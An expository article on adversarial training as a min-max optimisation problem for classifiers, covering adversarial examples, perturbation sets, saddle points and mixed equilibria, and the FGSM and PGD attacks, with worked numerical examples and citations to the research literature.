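# Adversarial training as a min-max problem, and its limits for non-differentiable models

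## Adversarial examples and the min-max training objective

Adversarial training trains classifiers to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. It fits the model to the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce within a fixed limit, whereas ordinary training uses the examples as they are. Mathematically, it minimises the maximum loss that an attacker can cause within that limit. The method was developed mainly for neural networks that recognise images, and Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, still describe it as the de facto approach to robustness against altered inputs.

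### Classifiers, loss and ordinary training

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and returns a label. Its parameters θ are adjustable numbers that determine which label it returns for a given input. Training uses a loss, L(θ, x, y), to measure how wrong the model is on an example whose correct label is y. Neural networks usually return a probability for each label, and the usual loss is then cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9 and rises to 2.303 when it is 0.1.

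Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here E is the average over examples from the data source, which in practice means the average over a training set. The search relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each variable, that shows how the loss changes when each variable moves a little. The parameter gradient holds the example fixed and varies θ, and gradient descent lowers the loss by moving θ in small steps against this gradient. The input gradient of the same loss holds θ fixed and varies x. Ordinary training doesn't need the input gradient, but an attacker can use it.

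### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within stated limits, so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would produce a chosen wrong label. They report finding such a change for every sample on every network they studied, from small classifiers of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) to AlexNet, a large network for photographs. AlexNet labelled a whole set of barely altered pictures "ostrich".

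Random noise does far less harm than targeted changes. In one comparison on MNIST, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while targeted changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced it to 0%. A model can therefore appear stable in tests with random noise and still have an adversarial example close to almost every input.

How much the attacker knows also matters. An attacker with white-box access has the model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, or build a substitute model from general knowledge of the architecture and training data. Substitutes work surprisingly well. Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples made for one network also fooled another, even one trained on separate data.

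### The perturbation set

The perturbation set S contains every change δ that the attacker may add to an input, so it defines how slight a change must be. The standard choice is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the set of all δ in which no coordinate exceeds ε in absolute value. For an image, this lets the attacker change every pixel at once, each by up to the budget ε in either direction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and 8 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

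Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that very small perturbations should not change the label, because an 8-bit image discards all differences below 1/255 of the brightness range and a classifier has no good reason to respond to them. The budgets above are much larger, and at those sizes the ℓ∞ ball only roughly approximates the set of images that look the same to a person. For example, slightly rotating a photograph changes some pixels enough to put it outside S, though nobody would relabel the picture. A budget can also be too large for any classifier to succeed. Once ε passes 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, which removes all information about the label.

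### The objective

With S fixed, the adversarial training objective is

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The objective is easiest to read from the inside out. The term L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss on the changed input with the original label, since the change is not supposed to alter the true label. The inner maximisation, over δ, finds the allowed change that increases the loss most while the model is fixed. The resulting loss is the robust loss of that example. The average runs over examples, each with its own worst δ. The outer minimisation, over θ, adjusts the model to reduce the average robust loss. Mądry and colleagues call this a saddle point problem, though a true saddle point may not exist. The attacker chooses δ after θ is fixed and knows θ, which is white-box access.

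The objective takes the maximum over changes to the input, rather than an average over random changes, because random changes mostly cancel out and rarely produce a hard case for the model to train on. Goodfellow and colleagues tested random changes as a control on MNIST. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples from a one-step attack. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% in one variant and 90.4% in the other, while training on adversarial examples cut it to 17.9%.

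If the robust cross-entropy loss on an example is below ln 2 (about 0.693), no perturbation in S can make the model misclassify that example, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. This is because a model that misclassifies an input gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least ln 2. The average robust loss gives a weaker guarantee. If the expected robust loss is 0.07, at most about one example in ten can be misclassified under some perturbation in S, because each such example has a robust loss of at least 0.693.

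The guarantee covers only changes within S. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3 remained robust at budgets up to 0.3, but its accuracy fell sharply at slightly larger budgets. The guarantee also requires the true inner maximum, which is normally unavailable for a neural network. People instead use an attack, an algorithm that approximates the maximum and may miss the worst change.

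Researchers therefore report both clean accuracy, which is measured on unchanged inputs, and robust accuracy, which is measured under a specified attack with a specified perturbation budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack. The MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 98.8%. Its robust accuracy was 93.2% under a white-box attack of 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% when the same attack ran for 100 steps from 20 starting points. Black-box attacks with examples from other networks never reduced its accuracy below 95.4%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 87.3%, and robust accuracy was 45.8% under the strongest white-box attack and 64.2% under the strongest black-box attack.

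A large robust loss is harder to interpret. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that with many labels, the change that maximises cross-entropy may not cause a misclassification. With ten labels, for example, one change might leave 0.11 on the correct label and less than 0.10 on each of the others. The prediction is still correct, but the loss is 2.21. Another change might put 0.49 on the correct label and 0.51 on a wrong one, which causes a misclassification with a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises the loss would pick the first change, which is harmless. Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker should maximise the lead of a wrong label over the correct one, while the defender keeps minimising cross-entropy. They also claim that using cross-entropy on both sides removes all guarantees, which seems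 too strong, because the ln 2 argument still holds whenever the exact maximum is small. But their objection is a reason not to treat a high robust loss as proof of an adversarial example, and not to rely on attacks that only maximise the loss.

### Where the formulation came from

Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose papers of 1939 and 1945 developed a theory of decisions under uncertainty. In this theory, a statistician who does not know the true state of the world can choose the procedure with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

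Robust optimisation later applied the same principle to planning and engineering problems with imprecise data. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, describe its basic device, an uncertainty set containing all the values the data might really have. The solver picks the solution with the smallest worst-case loss over this set. In least-squares regression, for example, minimising the worst error over all alterations of the data matrix up to size γ amounts to minimising the ordinary error plus γ times the length of the coefficient vector. The added term penalises large coefficients, and the linear classifier below behaves in a similar way.

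Goodfellow and colleagues had described adversarial training as minimising a worst-case error, but they trained their deep networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial loss. Two papers from November 2015 made the min-max problem the objective. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, stated it for a general loss and any norm ball, and credited Goodfellow and colleagues with the earlier discussion. Shaham and colleagues derived it from robust optimisation, with S as the uncertainty set. Both groups considered the exact inner maximum hard to compute in general, and replaced the loss or the network's output with a linear approximation around each example, which gives the attack in a single step.

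The min-max formula predated the 2017 work of Mądry and colleagues. They added much harder testing and evidence that, for the inner maximization problem, an attack of many small steps finds solutions of consistently similar quality. They bluntly pointed out that the 70% accuracy Shaham and colleagues had reported at a budget of 0.7 could only reflect a weak attack, because the grey-image attack defeats any classifier at that budget.

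### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier with two labels, the inner maximum has a closed form. The label y is +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of a weighted sum w·x + b. Its margin on an example is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), is the two-label form of cross-entropy. It falls as the margin rises, so the attacker maximizes the loss by minimizing the margin.

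Adding δ changes the margin by y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …). In an ℓ∞ ball the attacker sets each coordinate independently, so each term can be as negative as possible on its own. The best choice for coordinate j is −ε times y times the sign of wⱼ, and it lowers the margin by ε|wⱼ|. Summed over all coordinates, the loss of margin is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The robust loss is therefore

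ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁))

Feng and Paudice give the formula in this form, without the constant b. Goodfellow and colleagues multiply the penalty by y, which is correct for y = +1 but makes the attacker raise the margin when y = −1. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) notes this asymmetry and corrects it.

Suppose w = (2, −1), b = 0, and the example is x = (0.5, 0.2) with y = +1. The absolute weights sum to 3, so each 0.1 of budget lets the attacker reduce the margin by 0.3. The attacker does this by lowering the first coordinate and raising the second.

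| Budget ε | Worst input | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 0.3 | (0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.744 |

At ε = 0.3, the model misclassifies the input and the loss exceeds ln 2. The threshold for misclassification is ε = 0.8/3, or about 0.267. One line of arithmetic is enough to prove that no attack with a smaller budget can succeed on this example.

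The answer depends on the shape of S as well as its size. If S instead limits the Euclidean length of δ, the penalty becomes ε times the Euclidean length of w, as *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) shows. That length is 2.236 here, so at ε = 0.3 the margin falls only to 0.13 and the prediction does not change.

An attack can do more damage with more than two coordinates, because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately and the effects add up. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with an average absolute weight of 0.1, a budget of 0.25 can reduce the margin by 19.6. Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised the error of a logistic model classifying 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

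The formula also shows what the outer minimisation does. In the same example, the weights (2, 1) have a larger margin on the clean input than (2, 0), 1.2 against 1.0, because the second coordinate carries a little useful evidence. At ε = 0.3, however, (2, 0) has the larger worst-case margin, 0.4 against 0.3. The second coordinate is 0.2 and the attacker can change it by 0.3, so putting weight on it reduces the worst-case margin. Feng and Paudice prove more generally that when a linear classifier can separate the data even after every allowed change, gradient descent on the robust loss turns w towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin, which can differ from the direction that ordinary training finds.

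Finding the attacker's best move here required no derivatives, only that the loss falls as the margin rises and that a weighted sum can be separated by coordinate. The general objective doesn't involve derivatives either. Huang and colleagues note that L can be the plain error, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The model can be of any kind, including a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour rule, but the objective gives no method for finding the maximum. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, writes that computing it is hard outside trivial cases such as linear models, and that the most common strategy relies on the model being differentiable with respect to its input. A model without gradients needs a different strategy.

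## What a saddle point is and whether this problem has one

A saddle point is a pair of choices, one by each side, from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. In adversarial training, one choice is the model θ. The other is a complete attack a, a rule that assigns an allowed perturbation to every example. Write R(θ, a) for the model's average loss on the examples after the attack has altered them. The pair (θ*, a*) is a saddle point if, for every model θ and every attack a,

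R(θ*, a) ≤ R(θ*, a*) ≤ R(θ, a*)

The left inequality means that no attack gives θ* a higher loss than a* does. The right one means that no model has a lower loss than θ* against a*. Game theorists call such a pair (θ*, a*) a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses.

Min-max training has a weaker goal than finding a saddle point, which is to find the model with the lowest robust loss. That model, paired with the worst attack against it, automatically satisfies the left inequality. The right inequality can still fail, because another model may have a lower loss against that particular attack but a higher loss once the attacker adapts.

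### The minimax inequality

In the min-max problem, the defender commits to a model and the attacker replies. In the max-min problem, the attacker commits to one attack on the whole data set, and the defender then picks the best model against it. The two values always satisfy

max over a of min over θ of R(θ, a) ≤ min over θ of max over a of R(θ, a)

For any model θ and any attack a, the lowest loss that any model has under a is at most R(θ, a), which is at most the highest loss that any attack can cause θ. So any minimum loss the attacker can guarantee by moving first is no greater than any maximum loss the defender can guarantee by moving first, which means that neither side does worse by moving second.

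If a saddle point exists, the two values are equal. Conversely, if they are equal and each player has a choice that attains its value, those two choices form a saddle point. The standard tool for proving equality is Sion's 1958 minimax theorem. It applies when the loss is continuous, convex in the defender's choice θ and concave in the attacker's choice a, both sets of choices are convex, and at least one set is compact (closed and bounded, when finitely many numbers describe a choice). Convexity in θ means that a model halfway between two others never has a loss above the average of theirs, and concavity in a means that an attack halfway between two others never produces a loss below the average of theirs.

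Neural networks meet neither condition. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged, so every good network has equally good copies elsewhere in parameter space. If the loss were convex, the network halfway between two copies would be at least as good, but it is generally worse. Even the linear classifier fails the condition on the attacker's side, because its logistic loss is convex in δ rather than concave. In this literature, "saddle point problem" usually means only the min-max problem.

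### Two classifiers and two perturbations

The two values can differ even in a very small game. Suppose the defender has two classifiers and the attacker has two perturbations of a single example. Each classifier fails on a different perturbation, and the table shows the error for each pair.

| | Perturbation 1 | Perturbation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier B | 0 | 1 |

If the defender commits first, the attacker picks the perturbation that defeats the chosen classifier, so the min-max value is 1. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the other classifier, so the max-min value is 0. No cell is a saddle point, because the defender gains by switching wherever the error is 1, and the attacker gains by switching wherever it is 0. A training procedure that alternated between the two players' best replies would cycle through the cells forever.

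If the defender uses A with probability p and B otherwise, perturbation 1 causes an expected error of p and perturbation 2 an expected error of 1 − p. The defender minimises the larger of these by choosing p = 1/2, where both equal 1/2. An attacker who chooses between the perturbations with a fair coin also causes an expected error of 1/2, whichever classifier the defender uses. These two strategies are therefore a saddle point of the randomised game, known as a mixed Nash equilibrium. The attacker must commit before seeing which classifier the defender has drawn, because an attacker who saw it could still force an error every time.

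Every finite zero-sum game has a mixed equilibrium, and linear programming finds it in polynomial time. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) uses this fact by reducing the contest to a finite table of existing attacks and defences, so the solution covers only the attacks in the table.

### Randomised classifiers

The full game has infinitely many models and attacks. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) analyses it for two labels, with a small penalty on the attacker for either the number of examples it moves or the distance it moves them. The paper proves that no saddle point exists if both sides are deterministic. When the penalty is per example, the attacker moves only the examples that it can push across the decision boundary. This removes the positive examples from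 a strip on the positive side of the boundary but leaves the few negative examples there. The defender then does better by relabelling the strip as negative, and the old attack is no longer the best one.

Without a penalty for moving points, a saddle point can exist. Pinot and colleagues give the case of two bell curves on a line, one for each label. The attacker shifts every point by the full budget towards the boundary, and the best boundary is still the one midway between the curves. They call this equilibrium pathological because the attacker moves points even when it gains nothing. But the standard training objective doesn't penalise the attacker for moving points, so their theorem doesn't rule out a saddle point for it. They also conclude that no deterministic defence can be proof against every attack, meaning that after the defender retrains against the best attack, a different attack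 becomes the best. A model with the lowest robust loss can still exist.

Pinot and colleagues show that randomising helps in their game, where the attacker is penalised for perturbing inputs. For any deterministic classifier, they construct a second classifier that is the best response to the best attack on the first. A suitable random mixture of the two has a strictly lower worst-case risk than the first alone.

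They left open whether the randomised game has an equilibrium, because they could not establish the compactness that Sion's theorem needs. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) settled this for the game without a penalty. Its attacker may move each example at random within its ε-ball, and the paper proves that the set of data distributions the attacker can produce is convex and compact. The expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities, and therefore both convex and concave in them. Min-max then equals max-min for any bounded loss that is upper semicontinuous (it may jump up at a point, but not down). The theorem requires no derivatives, and it guarantees equilibria to any desired accuracy, and exact ones under a further condition on the set of models.

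In their motivating example, half the data sits at 0 with label −1, a quarter at −1 and a quarter at +1, both with label +1, and the attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier answers "+1" only below −1/2, and the other only above 1/2. Each has a robust error of 1. An even mixture of them has a robust error of 3/4, because pushing a point at 0 in either direction fools only one of the two classifiers. A classifier that always answers "−1" does better than the mixture, with a robust error of 1/2.

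This holds more generally for two labels when the attacker's moves carry no penalty. Let p(x) be the probability that a mixture answers "positive" on x, and consider the deterministic classifiers that answer "positive" wherever p(x) is at least some threshold t between 0 and 1. On a positive example, the attacker defeats every threshold above the lowest p it can reach. The share of such thresholds is one minus that p, which is also the mixture's worst expected error on the example. Negative examples work the same way. The mixture's robust error is therefore the average of the threshold classifiers' robust errors, so at least one of these classifiers has a robust error no higher than the mixture's. Randomising helps only if the defender can't use that classifier. The argument fails in the game with penalties, where the attacker incurs the full penalty for a move that succeeds only some of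 the time.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, Pinot and colleagues mixed an adversarially trained network, given weight 0.8, with a second network trained on adversarial examples crafted against the first. They attacked the mixture with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and returns to the perturbation set after each. At a perturbation budget of 0.031, the mixture's robust accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone, while clean accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

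The robust accuracy figure looks too high. An attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first network is as robust as the one reported separately, this leaves an expected accuracy of at most 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 = 0.536, even if the second network never makes a mistake. So this simpler attack should have done better than the one in the test. Pinot and colleagues say that their method gives no certified guarantee. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks and gained a little over one percentage point. Training two networks took them about four times as long as training one network with ordinary adversarial training, and they caution that the experiments required too much computation to support precise conclusions.

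An earlier randomised defence had already failed against a better attack. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed resizing and padding each image at random before classifying it. The strongest attack it tested optimised against a small, fixed set of these random patterns, and the paper dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack that bypassed the defence by optimising over the whole distribution of resizings and paddings. The equilibrium value of a randomised game already assumes an attacker who does this, but a measured robust accuracy accounts for such an attacker only if the tester's attack also optimises over the whole distribution.

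### A linear game where training misses the equilibrium

Even when a saddle point exists, updating the players in turn may not reach it. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove this for a linear classifier in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. In their data model, the features are independent given the label y, which is +1 or −1, and feature i has mean yμᵢ. The attacker can shift each feature by up to ε. A feature is robust if |μᵢ| exceeds ε. Otherwise it is non-robust, because the attacker can cancel or reverse its average relation to the label. The defender minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), plus a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector.

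Balcan and colleagues study a procedure that alternates exact best replies. The attacker computes the worst perturbation for the current weights, and the defender then fits new weights to the perturbed data from scratch. Consider a non-robust feature with mean 0.01 for the positive label and a perturbation budget of 0.02. If its weight is positive, the attacker shifts the mean to −0.01, and the refitted weight can't be positive. If the weight becomes negative, the attacker shifts the mean to 0.03, and the next weight can't be negative. Balcan and colleagues prove that this reversal happens for every non-robust feature. With enough such features, each with a mean below half the budget, and a large enough λ, the weights never converge.

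Yet the game has an equilibrium, and all its equilibria have the same classifier, which puts zero weight on every non-robust feature. The equilibrium attack shifts robust features by the full ε. It shifts non-robust features only far enough to make their means zero, so the defender has no reason to use them. Because those features have zero weight, the attacker gains nothing by shifting them further. The game has a saddle point even though it isn't convex-concave, so Sion's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

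Balcan and colleagues propose a remedy called optimal adversarial training. The worst perturbation of a linear model has a closed form, so they substitute it into the objective and minimise over the weights. The attack then changes with the weights during the fit, whereas the alternating procedure holds it fixed during each weight update. They prove that the solution gives non-robust features zero weight.

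One experiment used synthetic data with one robust feature, correct 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak non-robust ones. Alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the remedy reached about 70% on both, the accuracy of the robust feature alone. On MNIST digits 0 and 1, with a budget of 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was around 80% with the remedy and 20% without it.

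These results don't transfer directly to ordinary adversarial training, which doesn't refit the model completely between attacks. When the defender took a single gradient step per round on MNIST, the two methods performed about equally. This makes sense because, by Danskin's theorem, a single step with the attack held fixed normally also lowers the robust loss. Robust accuracy under alternating training dropped by 10 points with a second step and by almost 20 with a third, because the model trained for too long against an outdated attack. Balcan and colleagues leave the remedy for neural networks, which have no closed-form worst perturbation, to future work.

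### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

For losses that are neither convex nor concave, researchers often look for a local solution instead of a global one. In a talk on the work of Robey and colleagues, Cevher defines a local Nash equilibrium as a pair that satisfies the saddle-point inequalities against all nearby alternatives. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that even an approximate local equilibrium is hard to find in general for smooth functions under linear constraints. In the range of accuracies where such a solution must exist, finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general algorithm, and it includes finding Nash equilibria in ordinary games.

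They also proved that an algorithm limited to querying the function's values and gradients can need a number of queries that grows exponentially in the dimension, the required accuracy or the function's smoothness constants. This bound doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about complexity classes. For minimisation alone, projected gradient descent finds approximate local minima in the same setting with a modest number of queries.

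Unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy, the theorem rules out an efficient method with a guarantee for every problem of this form. Adversarial training of networks may still work. The theorem concerns the worst functions in a broad class, and a particular network and data set may be far easier. Its proof also relies on constraints that tie the two players' choices together, whereas in adversarial training the perturbation set doesn't depend on θ. Nor does a defender need an equilibrium, since a model with a low robust loss is useful even if another model would do better against the first model's worst attack.

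### Whether the game should be zero-sum

The results above assume that the attacker maximises the same quantity that the defender minimises. Robey and colleagues argue that in practice the attacker should maximise a different one. They start from the defender's goal of making few errors. If both sides used the plain error, the game would be zero-sum and the objective would be correct. But the error is piecewise constant. It stays flat as the input or the parameters change and jumps where the label changes, so its gradient gives no direction. Practitioners therefore replace it on both sides with a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy.

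A surrogate such as cross-entropy, once divided by ln 2, is an upper bound on the error. The defender can therefore limit the number of errors by lowering the surrogate, but the attacker can raise it without causing an error. This is why the harmless change in the earlier ten-label example had the larger loss. Robey and colleagues conclude that the two sides need different objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum.

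The reasoning about the attacker is sound, but it applies only when there are at least three labels. With two, cross-entropy rises exactly when the wrong label's lead over the correct one rises, so the same perturbation maximizes both. How often the problem matters with more labels is an empirical question.

For each wrong label j, the attack searches S for the perturbation that maximises j's lead, which is the score of j minus the score of the correct label. It then keeps the largest lead over all j. If that lead is positive, the attack has found an adversarial example, and otherwise none exists in S. Maximising this objective is equivalent to maximising the error, and the objective has useful gradients. But the equivalence holds for the true maximum, which gradient steps on a neural network can still miss. The attack also needs a separate search for every wrong label, which means nine per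 image on CIFAR-10.

Robey and colleagues compared their attack, BETA, with AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks, on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models then available. BETA used 30 steps and one start, while AutoAttack used 100 steps and five restarts. BETA was much simpler but slightly weaker, leaving robust accuracy 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher. An existing attack that also targets one wrong label at a time matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine models with the same number of steps. The choice of objective matters for an attack, but this comparison doesn't show that BETA improves on earlier targeted attacks.

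They also compared networks trained against ten-step BETA with networks trained against ten-step PGD on cross-entropy. The BETA-trained network's lowest accuracy under any of their five test attacks was 44.3% at its best checkpoint and 44.1% at the end of training. For the PGD-trained network, this figure fell from 43.6% at its best checkpoint to 39.5% at the end, an example of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new data declines as training continues. Saving the best checkpoint avoids most of that decline and reduces the advantage of BETA training to less than one point.

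## The inner maximisation and the attacks that approximate it

For a linear classifier, the signs of the weights determine the attacker's best perturbation. A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, because the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others. Most attacks therefore use the input gradient, which acts like a set of weights but is only reliable near the input where the attacker computed it.

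### The fast gradient sign method

Write g for the input gradient at the unchanged input x. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

The attacker can't change the first term, and the rest is a weighted sum like the linear classifier's, with g in place of the weights. In an ℓ∞ ball, each δⱼ should therefore have the full size ε and the same sign as gⱼ. The exact maximiser of the linearised loss is

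δ = ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this attack as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one forward pass to compute the loss from the input and one backward pass through the layers to compute the derivatives. It is the one-step attack in their MNIST experiments described earlier.

FGSM moves a pixel with a tiny derivative as far as one with a large derivative, because the ℓ∞ ball limits each pixel separately. If S limits the Euclidean length of δ instead, the best step on the linearised loss is ε g/‖g‖₂, so pixels with larger derivatives move further. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) gives both step directions.

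For logistic regression, FGSM gives the exact worst case derived earlier, because the signs of the input gradient are the same everywhere in the ball. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) shows that FGSM is also exact for linear regression with squared error, where the attacker pushes the prediction further in the direction of its existing error. In a neural network, the derivatives can change sign inside the ball, so a full-size step can overshoot.

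Suppose there is only one coordinate, S is the interval from −1 to 1, and the loss is 1 − (δ − 0.3)². At δ = 0 the loss is 0.91 and its derivative is 0.6. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.51 at δ = 1, so FGSM chooses that point. The actual loss at δ = 1 is 0.51, which is lower than before the attack.

### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) did this with its "basic iterative method", and Mądry and colleagues added a random starting point. Their attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), although it climbs the loss (it is descent on the negative of the loss). For an ℓ∞ ball it works as follows:

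1. Choose a random perturbation in S and add it to x.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current point, with the model fixed.
3. Move every coordinate by a step size α in the direction of the sign of its derivative.
4. Project the result back onto the perturbation set. Any coordinate more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest allowed value, and pixels also stay within the valid brightness range.
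5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

For example, with ε = 8 a pixel of brightness 100 can move between 92 and 108. If it has reached 107 and the next step would add 2, the projection puts it at 108.

In the one-dimensional example, PGD with a step of 0.1, started at 0 for comparison with FGSM, moves to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The loss rises from 0.91 to 0.96, 0.99 and then 1, the maximum, where the derivative is zero and the attack stops. If it started at 0.05, the attack would reach 0.25 and then alternate between 0.25 and 0.35, with a loss of 0.9975 at both, because each fixed step would carry it past the maximum at 0.3.

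Haldar and Song study an idealised version of PGD that follows the gradient itself in infinitely small steps and slides along the edge of the ball when it gets there. They show that the loss never falls along this path. But the path can end at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere in the ball. PGD has the same weakness, so testers usually run it from several random starts and count the model as wrong if any run succeeds.

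### The training loop and its cost

Adversarial training with PGD puts this search inside the ordinary training loop. For each batch of examples, the algorithm

1. runs PGD on every example with the parameters θ fixed,
2. computes the loss on the perturbed examples with their original labels,
3. computes the parameter gradient of that loss, treating the perturbations as constants, and
4. takes one gradient step on θ before moving to the next batch.

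The attack starts over for each batch because the model has changed since the last one. Mądry and colleagues used only one random start per example during training. They saw no benefit in restarts, since every example gets a new starting point the next time it comes up.

Ordinary training uses one forward and one backward pass per batch. A K-step attack adds K of each, so adversarial training needs K + 1 of each.

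| Training method | Attack steps | Forward passes per batch | Backward passes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PGD, CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| PGD, their MNIST settings | 40 | 41 | 41 |

The real ratio can be somewhat lower, because the attack's backward passes don't need parameter gradients and a good implementation skips them. If a forward pass, an input gradient and a parameter gradient each take about the same amount of computation, seven-step training takes 17 units of work where ordinary training takes 3, a little under six times as much.

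Haldar and Song propose replacing the search with a second neural network that takes an example and its label and returns a perturbation. The two networks train against each other, and producing an attack takes one pass through the attack network instead of a series of gradient computations. Haldar and Song prove that for sufficiently smooth losses, some network can approximate the ideal attack as closely as desired. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network, or that the attack network will keep up as the model under attack changes.

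### What the loss looks like inside the ball

The loss of a neural network is not concave in δ, so gradient steps might easily stop at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested how often this happens by running PGD many times on the same images. In one experiment, they ran it 20 times per example, each time from a random point in the ball, and the loss rose similarly in every run and levelled off after a few steps.

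They then took five examples from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each one. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

The runs reached different maxima. These were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a linear approximation there could not have found them.

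So there are many separate maxima with nearly equal loss, and it matters little which one PGD finds. Mądry and colleagues compare this to the common belief that, in ordinary training, a network's loss has many local minima with similar values.

But 100,000 starts is a small sample of a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image. If PGD reached a much higher maximum from one starting point in a million, 100,000 random starts would miss it about 90% of the time. They would probably find it if more than three starting points in 100,000 led to it. The experiment also covered only ten images.

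In their own tests, the starting point does matter for some images. On the MNIST network, going from one start to 20 lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points with 100 PGD steps and by 2.8 with 40. A small difference in loss can be enough to change the predicted label.

A loss that has levelled off is not a sign of robustness either. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The loss flattened before the last step, but the average loss curves looked similar for adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first misclassification separated the networks more clearly. The study is small and covers only one architecture and one dataset, but it makes sense that a plateau shows only that the attack has stopped improving.

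### The first-order adversary conjecture

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its input gradients. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no such attack will find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. If they're right, a network that resists PGD resists every first-order attack, so the defender could train against PGD alone.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compares robustness against gradient-based attacks to security in cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker limited to polynomial computation time can break it. An attacker with unlimited time might still succeed, but isn't a practical concern. Similarly, an isolated maximum with a much higher loss might exist, but it wouldn't matter if gradient methods could never find it.

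I think the analogy is weaker than it sounds.

 

Cryptographers usually base security on the difficulty of a specific problem, such as factoring large numbers, that many people have tried and failed to solve efficiently. The conjecture about PGD is instead supported only by the landscape experiments and a set of attacks that did no better. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the computational complexity of many machine-learning problems is poorly understood. They argue that first-order attacks are the right class to consider because nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses first-order methods.

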